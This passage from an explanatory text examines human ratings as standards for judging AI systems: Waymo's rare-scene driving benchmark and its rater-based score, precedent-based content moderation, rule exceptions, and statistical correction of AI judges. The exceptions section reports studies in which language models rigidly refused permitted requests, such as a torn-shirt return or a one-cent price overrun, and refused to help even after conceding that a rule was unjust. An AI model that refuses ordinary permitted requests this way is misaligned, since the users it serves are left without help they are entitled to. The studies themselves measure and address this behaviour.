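Driving companies have the platform's problem on a larger scale, because nearly all of their footage shows a car following its lane. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, searched its logs for rare events, such as a flock of birds on the road or a rider falling off a scooter. Experts then rated different things the car could have done next. Waymo used the ratings to score entries in a public competition, and several teams have since trained models on them.

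### Finding the scenes

Waymo's software had already labelled the logs with which objects were present and how they moved. To find rare scenes, engineers wrote rules that searched these labels for events such as cyclists losing control nearby or drivers cutting across the car's lane. They also used Google's Gemini to look for particular unusual objects. Human reviewers watched the resulting scenes and discarded any that weren't rare.

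Xu and colleagues report what happened when they applied this procedure to one recent set of logs.

| Stage | Miles | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| All logs | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| Kept by the automatic search | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| Kept by human reviewers (about 30% of those) | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

The competition page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, puts the frequency at 0.003%, but the mileage figures support 0.03%.

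With the automatic search, reviewers had to watch only one mile in every 928. They could remove false alarms from the miles it kept, but they couldn't find events in the other 6.38 million. And if Waymo's software failed to detect an object, no search rule about that object could apply. Reviewers could estimate how much the search missed by watching a random sample of the rejected miles. To be 95% confident that missed events were no more common than the ones they found, they would have to watch about 9,300 of those miles, more than they watched originally, without finding any events.

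Xu and colleagues also claim that their scenes are rarer than those in other driving datasets. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the rarity of each dataset's test scenes from 0 to 100, using the front-camera footage. The rarest tenth of Waymo's scenes averaged about 93, and Waymo's dataset scored higher than the others throughout. The claim is plausible, but the scores reflect Gemini's judgement of how unusual a scene looks, not how often such scenes occur. Gemini had also helped to pick some of the scenes.

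The finished dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, from a mixture of manual and autonomous driving. Waymo assigned 2,037 to training, 479 to validation and 1,505 to testing. It published expert ratings only for the validation scenes, and keeps the test ratings hidden so that it can use them to score the competition.

### What the experts rated

For each scene, labellers watched the whole video, then picked the earliest frame in which the event was visible and the car had begun to respond, and wrote down why they chose it. A motion model generated up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds. Software grouped these by features such as speed and lane changes, and usually passed fewer than 12 to the experts. The experts chose three, including at least one they considered appropriate, and scored each from 0 to 10.

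Every path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for violating safety or traffic law or reacting late, and 1 for braking unnecessarily or making poor progress. Experts may deduct more when a path has several faults. Xu and colleagues say in one place that at least one path in every scene scores above 6, and in another that the lowest top score for any scene is exactly 6, which they treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Applied literally, the scheme gives 8 both to a path whose only fault is a near miss and to one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress, so much depends on the experts' discretion.

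These ratings are far more considered than a choice between two clips in three seconds. The experts could move back and forth through the recording and see what other road users did next, which brings the target judgement close to informed reflection. But the other road users were reacting to what the car really did. If the car stopped and a pedestrian crossed, a path in which it drives on will seem to hit her, although she might have waited had it kept moving. The experts could also choose only from paths that the motion model had proposed. Xu and colleagues do not report how often two experts would have given the same path similar scores.

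### Why one recorded path is a poor standard

It would have been much cheaper to skip the ratings and compare each predicted path with the one the car took. The usual measure is average displacement error, the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions.

Suppose a car is travelling at 11 metres per second, about 40 km/h, when a large box appears in its lane. In the recording, the car moves into the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, and keeps its speed. One model predicts that the car will brake evenly and stop within four seconds, short of the box. This predicted path is, on average, about 11 metres from the recorded one. A second model predicts that the car will drive straight into the box, but this path is never more than 3.5 metres from the recorded one. The distance measure therefore ranks the collision well above the safe stop.

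Training on recorded paths can cause a related problem. If half of drivers pass the box on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error goes down the middle, into the box.

The recorded path may not even be a good one, because *GRAVA* (2026) points out that it may reflect overcautious waiting or the habits of the fleet that collected the data. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) compared recorded human paths with millions of alternatives, using a rule-based score out of 100, and found a higher-scoring alternative in 61.3% of scenes. Of the 45,413 recorded paths that scored below 95, all but 160 lost weighted points only for slow progress. This is consistent with overcaution, but a rule-based score can't show why a driver held back, so some of the higher-scoring paths may just be less careful.

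### The Rater Feedback Score

Waymo's alternative, the Rater Feedback Score, compares a prediction with all three rated paths, three seconds and five seconds into the future. For each rated path, the prediction earns

score = s × 0.1^max(max(Δlng/τlng, Δlat/τlat) − 1, 0)

Here, s is the experts' rating, Δlng is how far the prediction is ahead of or behind the rated path, and Δlat is how far it is to the side. The tolerances τlng and τlat define a rectangle, called the trust region, around the rated position. The tolerances below apply at speeds of 11 metres per second or faster.

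| Time | Tolerance to the side (τlat) | Tolerance ahead or behind (τlng) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

The tolerances shrink at lower speeds. They are halved below 1.4 metres per second, and multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4)/9.6 at speeds v between 1.4 and 11. A prediction inside the trust region earns the full rating. Outside it, the score falls by a factor of ten for each further multiple of the tolerance. Xu and colleagues take the highest of the three scores at each of the two times, average them, and raise the result to 4 if it is lower. A system's overall score is its average across 11 categories of scene.

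In the example with the box, suppose the experts gave 9 to changing lanes, 8 to stopping and 4 to driving on. A model predicts the same lane change at a higher speed. After three seconds it is 3 metres ahead of the rated path and 0.3 metres to the side. Both distances are within the tolerances, so it earns 9. After five seconds it is 9 metres ahead, which is 1.25 times the tolerance, so it earns

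9 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.1

The other two rated paths are too far away to matter, and the average is 7.0. A model that stops exactly as in the rated path would score 8, and one that drives into the box would score 4. Unlike the distance measure, this scoring ranks the safe stop above the collision.

The paper's formula uses the highest result from the rated paths, but Waymo's competition rules use the rating of the closest path. *NTR* (2026), which describes a system tested on the benchmark, gives the same rule as the competition. Suppose that one rated path passes a cyclist with plenty of room and scores 9, while another passes too close and scores 5. After three seconds, the prediction lies between them, 0.6 metres from the dangerous path and 0.9 metres from the safe one. It is in both trust regions, so it earns 9 by the paper's formula and 5 by the competition's. The competition's rule seems better,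 because it doesn't give a prediction the rating of a safe path when a dangerous one is closer.

Under either rule, a path can hit something after two seconds and still score well if it is in the right place at three and five seconds. The minimum score of 4 also hides how bad the worst predictions are. If a system that averages 8.2 starts to predict a fatal collision in one scene in a hundred, its average falls by only about 0.04, roughly the difference between one leading system and the next.

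Xu and colleagues tested the score on four versions of a simple model. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 when they trained the model on rare scenes, to 7.30 when they added more cameras, and to 7.39 when they let the model sample several answers. One would expect these improvements, but the test doesn't establish that a higher score means fewer accidents.

The method works because distance between paths is easy to measure, and two paths half a metre apart should usually get similar ratings. The platform's notices to users can't be compared this way, because adding "not" to a notice barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. A person or a model would have to decide which of the rated notices a new one resembles.

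### Two rankings of the same systems

Xu and colleagues plotted both measures for 19 competition entries and found only a mild relationship between them. WayNet had one of the smallest average distances, 2.8 metres, but a lower Rater Feedback Score than most. HMVLM had a larger average distance than many entries but scored near the top.

The two measures agree better across ten more recent results. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists both for its own system and nine others, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.83. The best three systems, GGDriver, the one described in *DriveMA* (2026), and RAP, rank in opposite orders on the two measures. FROST-Drive is last by distance, but the experts rated it above three systems, including DrivePI, which does much better on distance.

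| System | Rater Feedback Score | Place out of ten | Average distance over 5 seconds | Place out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGDriver | 8.110 | 1 | 2.68 m | 3 |
| DriveMA | 8.075 | 2 | 2.66 m | 2 |
| RAP | 8.043 | 3 | 2.65 m | 1 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 7 | 3.57 m | 10 |
| DrivePI | 7.516 | 10 | 2.91 m | 7 |

Distance therefore separates strong systems from weak ones reasonably well but helps little in choosing among the best. The competition measures distance from the path that experts rated highest, not from the recorded one. The rankings still differ, which suggests that the problem is using any single path as the standard.

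A prediction can also be close to a path that experts rated without being close to one they rated highly. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports that RAP's predictions fell inside a trust region in 70.7% of cases, more often than any other system's, but that the paper's own system had a slightly higher Rater Feedback Score on the validation scenes, 7.96 against 7.91. In the other 29% of cases, experts had not rated any path close to RAP's, so its score reflects its distance from a path they had rated.

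### Training on the ratings

The formula can also replace a reward model. Three ratings are enough to score any number of paths for the same scene, so a policy can learn by trial and error without further human work.

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poutine* with a 3-billion-parameter language model that could also read images. They first trained it to imitate the driving in 83 hours of ordinary recordings from Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. They then used the 479 rated validation scenes for reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed eight paths per scene. The score on the hidden test rose from 7.91 to 7.99, and Poutine came first in the 2025 competition.

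The ratings made a real but small difference. Imitation learning already accounted for most of the model's performance, judging by its scores on the validation scenes before reinforcement learning.

| Training | Score on validation scenes |
|---|---|
| No driving data | 5.59 |
| Ordinary Japanese driving only | 7.74 |
| Waymo's rare scenes only | 7.95 |
| Both | 8.12 |
| Recorded path, for comparison | 8.13 |

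Training on ordinary driving from another country, where people drive on the other side of the road, raised the model's score most of the way to that of the recorded path. This is good evidence that training on common cases can help with rare ones, at least where the same skills apply. It doesn't show that the model drove as well as an expert, because the raters preferred a different path to the recorded one, and sometimes Waymo's own software was driving when the path was recorded.

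It's also unclear how much of the improvement from 7.91 to 7.99 came from the experts' judgement, because reinforcement learning also gave the model 479 more rare scenes to practise on. In a separate experiment, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of the scenes and found that the score rose on the remaining 63 too, but that is too few scenes to measure the gain precisely. Training on the same scenes with distance as the reward would have helped to separate the two effects.

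Xu and colleagues compare Poutine with AutoVLA, a similar system that used distance as its reward and scored only 7.56. They attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its reward. But the two systems also had different training data and prompts, and in Sun's table Poutine does better on distance too, with 2.74 metres to AutoVLA's 2.96. If the reward were the main difference, AutoVLA should have beaten Poutine on distance, since it was trained on that measure.

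Later systems use the ratings in other ways. *DriveMA* also uses them as a reward for reinforcement learning. GGDriver produces 64 candidate paths and learns to predict each one's Rater Feedback Score so it can pick the best.

The highest published result comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). They used Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning and then builds a path in ten steps. The reasoning is often wrong, so they trained a small controller to decide how strongly the reasoning should influence the path at each step. They tried different strengths at each step, let the model finish the path, and scored the result against the ratings. They used only 120 rated scenes and did not change Alpamayo itself.

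| System | Use of the ratings | Score on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine before reinforcement learning | None | 7.91 |
| Poutine | Reward, 479 scenes | 7.99 |
| DriveMA, larger version | Reward, 479 scenes | 8.079 |
| GGDriver | Target for choosing among candidate paths | 8.110 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with controller | Training the controller, 120 scenes | 8.135 |

The controller raised the score from 8.24 to 8.30 on the 358 rated scenes that Seo and Joa held out. When they instead used the ratings to fine-tune the part of Alpamayo that generates the path, the score fell to 8.19. With so few ratings, adjusting one setting was evidently safer than retraining the model. They chose the version of the controller that did best on those same 358 scenes, so the 8.30 is slightly inflated, but all four versions beat the unmodified model.

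The order of the leading systems may be partly due to chance. If scores on individual scenes have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05, twice the gap between the top two. The recorded path's score of 8.13 can't be compared directly with these results because it comes from the validation scenes. Even before it had trained on any ratings, Poutine scored 0.21 lower on the hidden test than on validation.

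These teams also trained on the same formula the competition uses to score them, so the results can't reveal overoptimisation. A better check would be to have experts rate the paths that the trained systems now choose. Even if a system always matched the experts' favourite path, that would show it works only on the kinds of event the search had found.

### From predicted paths to driving

All these scores are for predictions. The model sees a recording up to a certain moment and predicts a five-second path, but no car follows it. In traffic, a small error changes what the car sees next, as it did for the kart in the racing game. Xu and colleagues tested predictions because simulating the cameras realistically would have cost too much.

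Seo and Joa provide some evidence on how much this matters, using a simulator built from recordings of real drives. Halving the influence of Alpamayo's reasoning brought its predicted paths 10% closer to the recorded ones, and the model passed 254 of 300 simulated scenes, compared with 252 before. With an adaptive controller, the predictions were 16.5% closer, and the model passed 262 scenes, with 7 at-fault collisions instead of 13. Better predictions can therefore lead to better driving, but the size of the improvement in predictions is a poor guide to the size of the improvement in driving. The controller in this test had learned from distances to recorded paths, so the result provides little evidence about the value of expert ratings.

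Sun and colleagues tested GGDriver's design on 220 short routes in another simulator. It completed 45% of them successfully, 10 percentage points more than the next best system in their comparison.

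## Carrying human decisions to new cases: precedents, rules and AI judges

Waymo can extend its experts' ratings by measuring the distance between paths, but with comments, someone has to decide which past comments a new one resembles. In common-law courts, which face the same task, lawyers look up earlier cases and argue about which are alike in the respects that matter, and the judge follows those. If a platform did the same, one careful decision about a comment in which a woman reports a slur could settle how to treat the next such comment, whereas training a model might take 150 labels.

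### Deciding by precedent

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned this idea into a procedure that either people or a language model can follow. A precedent is a past case with its human decision, used to decide a similar new case. The procedure has three steps:

1. Retrieve similar cases. An embedding model turns each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar content get similar lists. Software then finds the k past comments closest to the new one. Chen and Zhang set k to 15.
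2. Select the cases that apply. A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent if its circumstances are substantially similar, and sets it aside if it differs in some critical respect.
3. Derive the decision. The new comment gets the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, the closest precedent among the tied decisions settles it.

The table applies this to the bus comment, with k set to 5. The past comments and distances are invented, and X and Y again stand for two slurs.

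| Past comment | Distance | Past decision | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an X, get off this bus." | 0.21 | Remove | No, it attacks someone |
| "Some X sat next to me on the bus." | 0.24 | Remove | No, the slur is the writer's own |
| "A teacher called my son a Y." | 0.29 | Keep | Yes |
| "My boss called me an idiot in front of everyone." | 0.33 | Keep | Yes |
| "My dad called them all Xs, and he was right." | 0.35 | Remove | No, the writer agrees with the slur |

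Reviewers kept both of the selected comments, so the platform keeps the new one. A simple vote of all five would have removed it by three to two. A direct insult is the closest match because it shares both the slur and the bus with the new comment.

If the reviewer finds that none of the retrieved cases applies, Chen and Zhang treat this as a tie among all of them and follow the closest one. In this example, that would mean removing the comment. This is a poor rule for new kinds of cases, because the closest retrieved case may have little to do with them. It would be better to pass such a comment to a person, whose decision could then serve as the first precedent for similar comments.

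The archive also has to contain a suitable case. A random archive of 500 decisions would probably include no comment that reports a slur. Related cases can be used instead, as the comment about the boss is here. But a platform that already knows about a difficult type of case would do better to decide an example carefully and add it to the archive than to wait for one to turn up.

A decision that governs many cases also needs to be right. If a hurried reviewer with a 40% error rate makes it, there is a 40% chance that the platform will repeat her mistake in all of those cases.

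### Precedents compared with guidelines

Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on two tasks. The first was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The correct answer was whatever the community's moderators had done, and the 35 participants came from the communities themselves. The second task was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. All 60 participants had seen toxic posts online, and they formed two groups, those who had been targets of such posts and those who had not. The correct answer for each group was the average rating that people with the same experience had given in an earlier study.

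Some participants used precedents, and others used the community's published guidelines or the rating instructions from the earlier study. GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks both ways. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Seen toxic posts, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Seen toxic posts and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
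| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but the human results come from few cases. Each person judged ten, and everyone from r/Coronavirus judged the same ten. The results for GPT-4 Turbo are less likely to be due to chance.

After marking the precedents, participants gave their own final decision, which could differ from what the precedents implied. In the four groups where precedents had improved accuracy, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. Seeing similar cases therefore did not help much by itself, and the gain came from making the selected precedents binding. One explanation is that people can recognise which cases are alike even when they disagree with how the community decided them, and binding precedents keep that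 disagreement from affecting the decision.

r/AmItheAsshole showed the opposite pattern. Free decisions made after seeing the precedents were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on guidelines, while binding precedents brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community tolerates ambiguous comments, so cases and guidelines lead to similar results there. That might explain why binding precedents did not help, but not why free decisions did.

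The test measures agreement with past decisions, so if a platform's moderators had always removed quoted slurs, the method would produce more removals and count them as correct. The language model's instructions for selecting cases were also too loose, because they described a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the past one. A direct insult containing the same slur as the bus comment would meet that standard. For rare cases, the instructions should tell the model to check whether the reason for the old decision still holds.

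### Rules, rubrics and exceptions

Most platforms start from written rules. A rule such as "remove comments that contain a slur" covers every comment, including kinds nobody has seen yet, and users can read it before they post. But it would wrongly remove the bus comment. The platform could add an exception for comments that report or condemn someone else's use of a slur.

A rubric instead adds up points for several criteria. For example, a comment might lose 5 points for containing a slur and 5 for attacking someone, and gain 3 for attributing the slur to somebody else and 2 for objecting to it. The platform removes any comment that scores below 0. The bus comment scores 0 and stays up, while "You are an X" scores −10. If the platform gave 2 points for attribution instead of 3, it would remove the bus comment. An exception cancels a rule, but in a rubric the same consideration has to outweigh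 the others, and someone has to choose the weights. Rubrics work better for qualities that come in degrees, like those Zhang and colleagues scored in medical answers.

Nobody can write down every exception in advance, so a system also needs to recognise when people would make one. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin et al., 2022) tested this with situations such as jumping a queue, comparing models' answers with the share of people who found breaking the rule acceptable. Most models either rejected nearly every violation or allowed almost any. The best method, prompting InstructGPT to reason in steps, reached an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 64.47%, about 10.5 points higher than without the steps. These models are now several generations old.

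In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked models to make the decisions themselves. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and six versions of a request that broke it to different degrees. In one, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the people asked, 72.7% would accept the return, while models nearly always refused. In another, a friend says not to pay more than $10 for flour for a birthday cake, and the flour costs $10.01. In this case, 92.3% of people would buy it.

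The 303 participants, all in the United States, considered how far each request broke the policy. For example, 90.6% refused a delivery 15 miles outside a shop's delivery area, but 59.6% approved one that was 0.01 miles outside. Most models refused both. Across the 60 combinations of scenario and severity, people refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, Claude in 58, Llama in 55 and Gemini in 48. Asking models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. When told to weigh consequences, GPT-4o still declined to buy the flour because the extra cent might upset the friend.

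Training on people's answers helped much more. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, from a different scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 explanations per scenario than from 303 yes-or-no answers. The paper's abstract concludes that explanations were critical, but Gemini did better with yes-or-no answers. The last row is the most relevant to uncommon cases, because it shows that training on one policy also helped with others. However, Gemini came closer to people's decisions on policies it had not trained on than on those it had, so part of the improvement may be a general shift towards saying yes. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues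 checked for this and concluded that it couldn't account for the results.

These answers may also be the wrong target. The participants were members of the public deciding quickly, with no responsibility for the consequences. In one scenario, 79.1% approved welfare benefits for a family earning a dollar over the limit. A benefits office might have good reasons to refuse, and the researchers acknowledge that strictness can be preferable where exceptions have legal consequences.

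Models seem to handle exceptions better when those exceptions are already documented. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested exceptions documented in professional practice and found that 3.5% of responses failed to apply a justified exception, while 1.3% applied an unjustified one. These rates are far lower than the refusal rates in the shirt and flour scenarios, where the policy mentioned no exceptions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tasks, but it suggests that a platform should write down the exceptions it knows about.

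A model may also recognise a good reason for an exception without acting on it. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), models' judgements about whether someone had broken a rule depended on both its wording and its purpose, as people's do. But *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) found that models refused 75.4% of requests to help someone get around a rule that was unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. In 57.5% of cases, the models discussed what was wrong with the rule and still declined. Helping a user break a rule is different from deciding a case under one, so moderation models may be less rigid.

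Giving an AI judge a long rulebook can make it flag fewer violations. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested AI judges on 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The judges were less likely to flag a violation of a rule when they saw it among all the others than when they saw it alone. A platform that puts its whole rulebook into one prompt may therefore miss real abuse, and should consider checking the most important rules separately.

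### The bus comment under a rule and a precedent

Suppose the platform's rule is now "remove comments that contain a slur, unless the writer is reporting or condemning someone else's use of it". The bus comment stays up, and so does "A teacher called my son a Y". But "My dad called them all Xs, and he was right" also reports someone else's use of a slur, so the exception, read literally, protects it. A reviewer comparing it with the bus comment would notice that this writer agrees with the insult, so the reviewer would not treat the bus comment as a precedent.

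The platform could rewrite the exception to exclude writers who agree with the slur. But suppose a historian then posts a list of slurs from 1930s newspapers, without comment. She is arguably reporting their use, but nobody insulted her, and the bus comment offers little guidance. Rewording the rule after each unexpected case would eventually make it too long to use. A reviewer can instead record the decision on her post as a precedent, along with the reason for it, and leave the rule unchanged. Chen and Zhang also see cases and rules as complementary.

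Neither method helps when the reviewer lacks the relevant facts. If the woman answers a friend's question by posting only the man's words, the reviewer must see the question to apply either the exception or the precedent. The archive should therefore store the thread with each decision, and the embedding model should take the thread as input too. Otherwise the platform may retrieve her comment as a precedent for a direct insult with the same wording.

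A sensible approach is to apply the rule first and look for precedents only when its wording is unclear. If no precedent applies, or good precedents conflict, the system should defer to a person and add the person's decision to the archive.

### Correcting an AI judge

An AI judge can select precedents or apply the rule to far more comments than reviewers could. To find out whether it does so as people would, and to improve it, a developer can use the following loop:

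1. Have experts label a set of cases, and hold some of them back.
2. Run the judge on the rest and compare its verdicts with the labels.
3. Study the mismatches, and decide in each case whether the judge, the label or the rule is at fault.
4. Revise the judge's prompt, its stored examples or its weights.
5. Test the new version on the held-back cases, and keep it only if it does better there.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports six rounds of prompt revision for an AI judge that rated software quality from 1 to 5, using a benchmark of 54 code directories. Exact agreement is the share of ratings that matched the reference label, and average error is measured in points on the rating scale.

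| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for programs that leak memory | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to check its reasoning step by step | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for interfaces that never close event subscriptions | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
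| 6 | Reason written before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions produced no overall improvement. The only gain came from having the judge write its reason before its score. According to Wahi, a judge that writes the score first is committed to it and then produces a justification for it. The change takes almost no effort, so developers might as well make it, although the gain over the original prompt was only three directories.

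Rounds 3 and 5 each targeted a known kind of mistake, as an exception for quoted slurs would. A new instruction could fix the one or two directories it was written for and still leave overall agreement unchanged or lower. A developer who adds an instruction for a rare case should therefore test it on several examples of that case and on the whole set.

Wahi also reports 80% agreement on the 15 directories used to tune the judge, against 51.9% on all 54. If the 54 include those 15, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. The drop looks like overfitting, but the labels also came from different sources. Senior engineers had scored only 15 directories. A language model scored the other 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, so for most of the benchmark the loop measured agreement with another model.

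Labels can also be wrong. In another of Wahi's projects, a software bug labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. Because the system kept flagging missing tax clauses in contracts labelled compliant, the automatic optimiser deleted the instructions to check for those clauses. If a hurried reviewer marked the bus comment for removal, a similar loop might delete the exception for reported slurs. A person should therefore examine mismatches between the labels and the judge's decisions before anyone changes the judge, especially in rare cases, where a bad label may be the only label.

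Even careful experts may not have fixed standards when they begin. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people's criteria shift as they grade, because they partly work out their criteria by judging outputs. Suppose a reviewer labels 200 comments and meets the first quoted slur at number 120. She decides that the speaker's intention matters more than the word, and judges the remaining 80 accordingly. An AI judge that follows her new standard perfectly will disagree with some of her first 119 labels. If the developer treats those disagreements as errors, correcting them will push the AI judge back towards a standard she has abandoned.

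If a reviewer's criteria change while she is labelling, she can revisit her earlier labels once the criteria have settled and record which version of the rule each label followed. Uncommon cases are especially likely to cause such changes because they raise questions that ordinary cases do not. Showing reviewers some difficult examples at the start may therefore be efficient.

### Changing the judge's memory or its inputs

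A developer can also give the judge a memory instead of changing its prompt, as Databricks' *MemAlign* does. When an expert explains what was wrong with a verdict, a language model turns the explanation into a general principle, such as judging safety by intent and not just by wording. The system also stores the case. For each new input, the judge receives all the principles and the most similar stored cases, five in Databricks' main tests.

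Databricks, which developed MemAlign, claims that it adapts a judge to 50 examples in about 40 seconds for $0.03, compared with 9 to 85 minutes and $1 to $5 for tools that rewrite prompts automatically. Databricks reports that MemAlign's judges often exceeded 90% accuracy on cases they had received feedback on, while the other tools levelled off at 70–80%. It also reports that on new cases, MemAlign was better than the other tools at judging whether answers were correct and about as good on the other criteria.

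Even on those figures, the advantage is much clearer for cases the judge has already seen. That is still useful for the platform, because a corrected mistake on the bus comment should stay corrected, and the correction should help with the next near-identical comment. Experts can also delete a stored case when they change their minds, which is much harder to do with a lesson that training has spread across a model's weights. However, the language model may draw too broad a principle from one correction. Since the judge is given every principle each time, "allow reported speech" would affect all later comments, so someone should read the principles before the judge uses them.

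With more labels, a developer can train the judge. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a soft prompt, a sequence of 32 vectors placed before the text. The vectors act like extra words in the prompt but do not correspond to any real words. The judge rated replies from an online shop's chatbot from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The study used 9,615 replies for training and 1,941 for testing, each rated by three people.

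The researchers trained soft prompts for four small models. Agreement with the human ratings rose for all four models on all three criteria. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The largest model, with 9 billion parameters, agreed with people more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.6 Terra did, although those two had no training on the ratings. The main results are slightly too high because, for each model and criterion, they use whichever of two starting points for the soft prompt did better on the test data.

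Some of the untrained models had done so badly that they had a lot of room to improve. One used the toxicity scale partly in reverse, so flipping its scores raised alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. Giving the 9-billion-parameter model the longer guideline written for the human raters raised its alpha on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 without any training. Soft prompts did better still, but a developer should try the full guideline first.

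The test also contained few cases that would worry a moderator, because most replies scored 4 or 5 for toxicity, which means they were polite. To see whether the training would transfer, Janusko and colleagues used 940 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people. Training on the shop's chatbot improved all four models on ToxiGen, but the best reached an alpha of only 0.62 and the next best 0.41. Evidently some of what a judge learns from ordinary cases transfers to different ones, but a good score on the original kind of case is a poor guide to how much.

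### Correcting an average

A developer who only needs to know how a system performs overall can sometimes correct the judge's results without changing the judge. If a judge gives higher scores than people do, for example, the developer can replace each score with the human score at the same percentile. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 such methods on five datasets, and 14 of them significantly reduced the error. But the median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494, because the corrections changed the scale and not the order of the items. If a judge rates the bus comment as more hateful than a real insult, these corrections won't reverse that.

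A similar correction exists for pass rates. Suppose users appeal against 10,000 removals, and an AI judge checks whether each removal was right. It approves 6,200 of them, an observed pass rate of 0.62. Comparison with human labels has shown that the judge approves 90% of right removals, which is its sensitivity, and rejects 80% of wrong ones, which is its specificity. If θ is the true share of right removals, then the judge should approve

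0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ)

of all removals. Setting this equal to 0.62 and solving for θ gives the true rate. The general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for AI judges, is

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The calculation here is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60.

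| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal was right | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Removal was wrong | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,200 | 3,800 | 10,000 |

The observed rate is only 2 points too high because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The correction removes those 2 points but leaves all 1,400 wrong verdicts in place. It can't identify the 800 users whose appeals the judge wrongly rejected, so the platform still needs people to review individual appeals.

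The correction is also only as precise as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If they come from 200 randomly chosen appeals that people have labelled, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.67, however many verdicts the judge produces. Counting the right removals among those 200 appeals, without using the judge, would give an interval of almost the same width. A judge has to be more accurate than this one to add anything to the labels used to check it. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

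The labels become more valuable if the platform can reuse them. The correction still works next month if the share of right removals has changed, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not. But these depend on the kind of case. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 appeals concern comments like the one about the bus. All 100 removals were wrong, but the judge approves 90 of them because it also treats quoted slurs as abuse. Applying the overall sensitivity and specificity to this group gives

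(0.90 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 1.00

The corrected rate implies that all of these removals were right, but none were. If such appeals became more common, the overall figure would be wrong too.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's errors separately for each group of cases, correcting each group's rate, and then averaging. This would fix the problem if the platform had enough labels for each group. But a type that makes up 1% of appeals will appear about twice in 200 random labels, and has a 13% chance of not appearing at all. If two cases appear and the judge gets both right, its error rate on that type could still plausibly be as high as 78%. The platform would therefore have to search for appeals that quote a slur and have people judge them.

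## When people disagree with each other or with themselves

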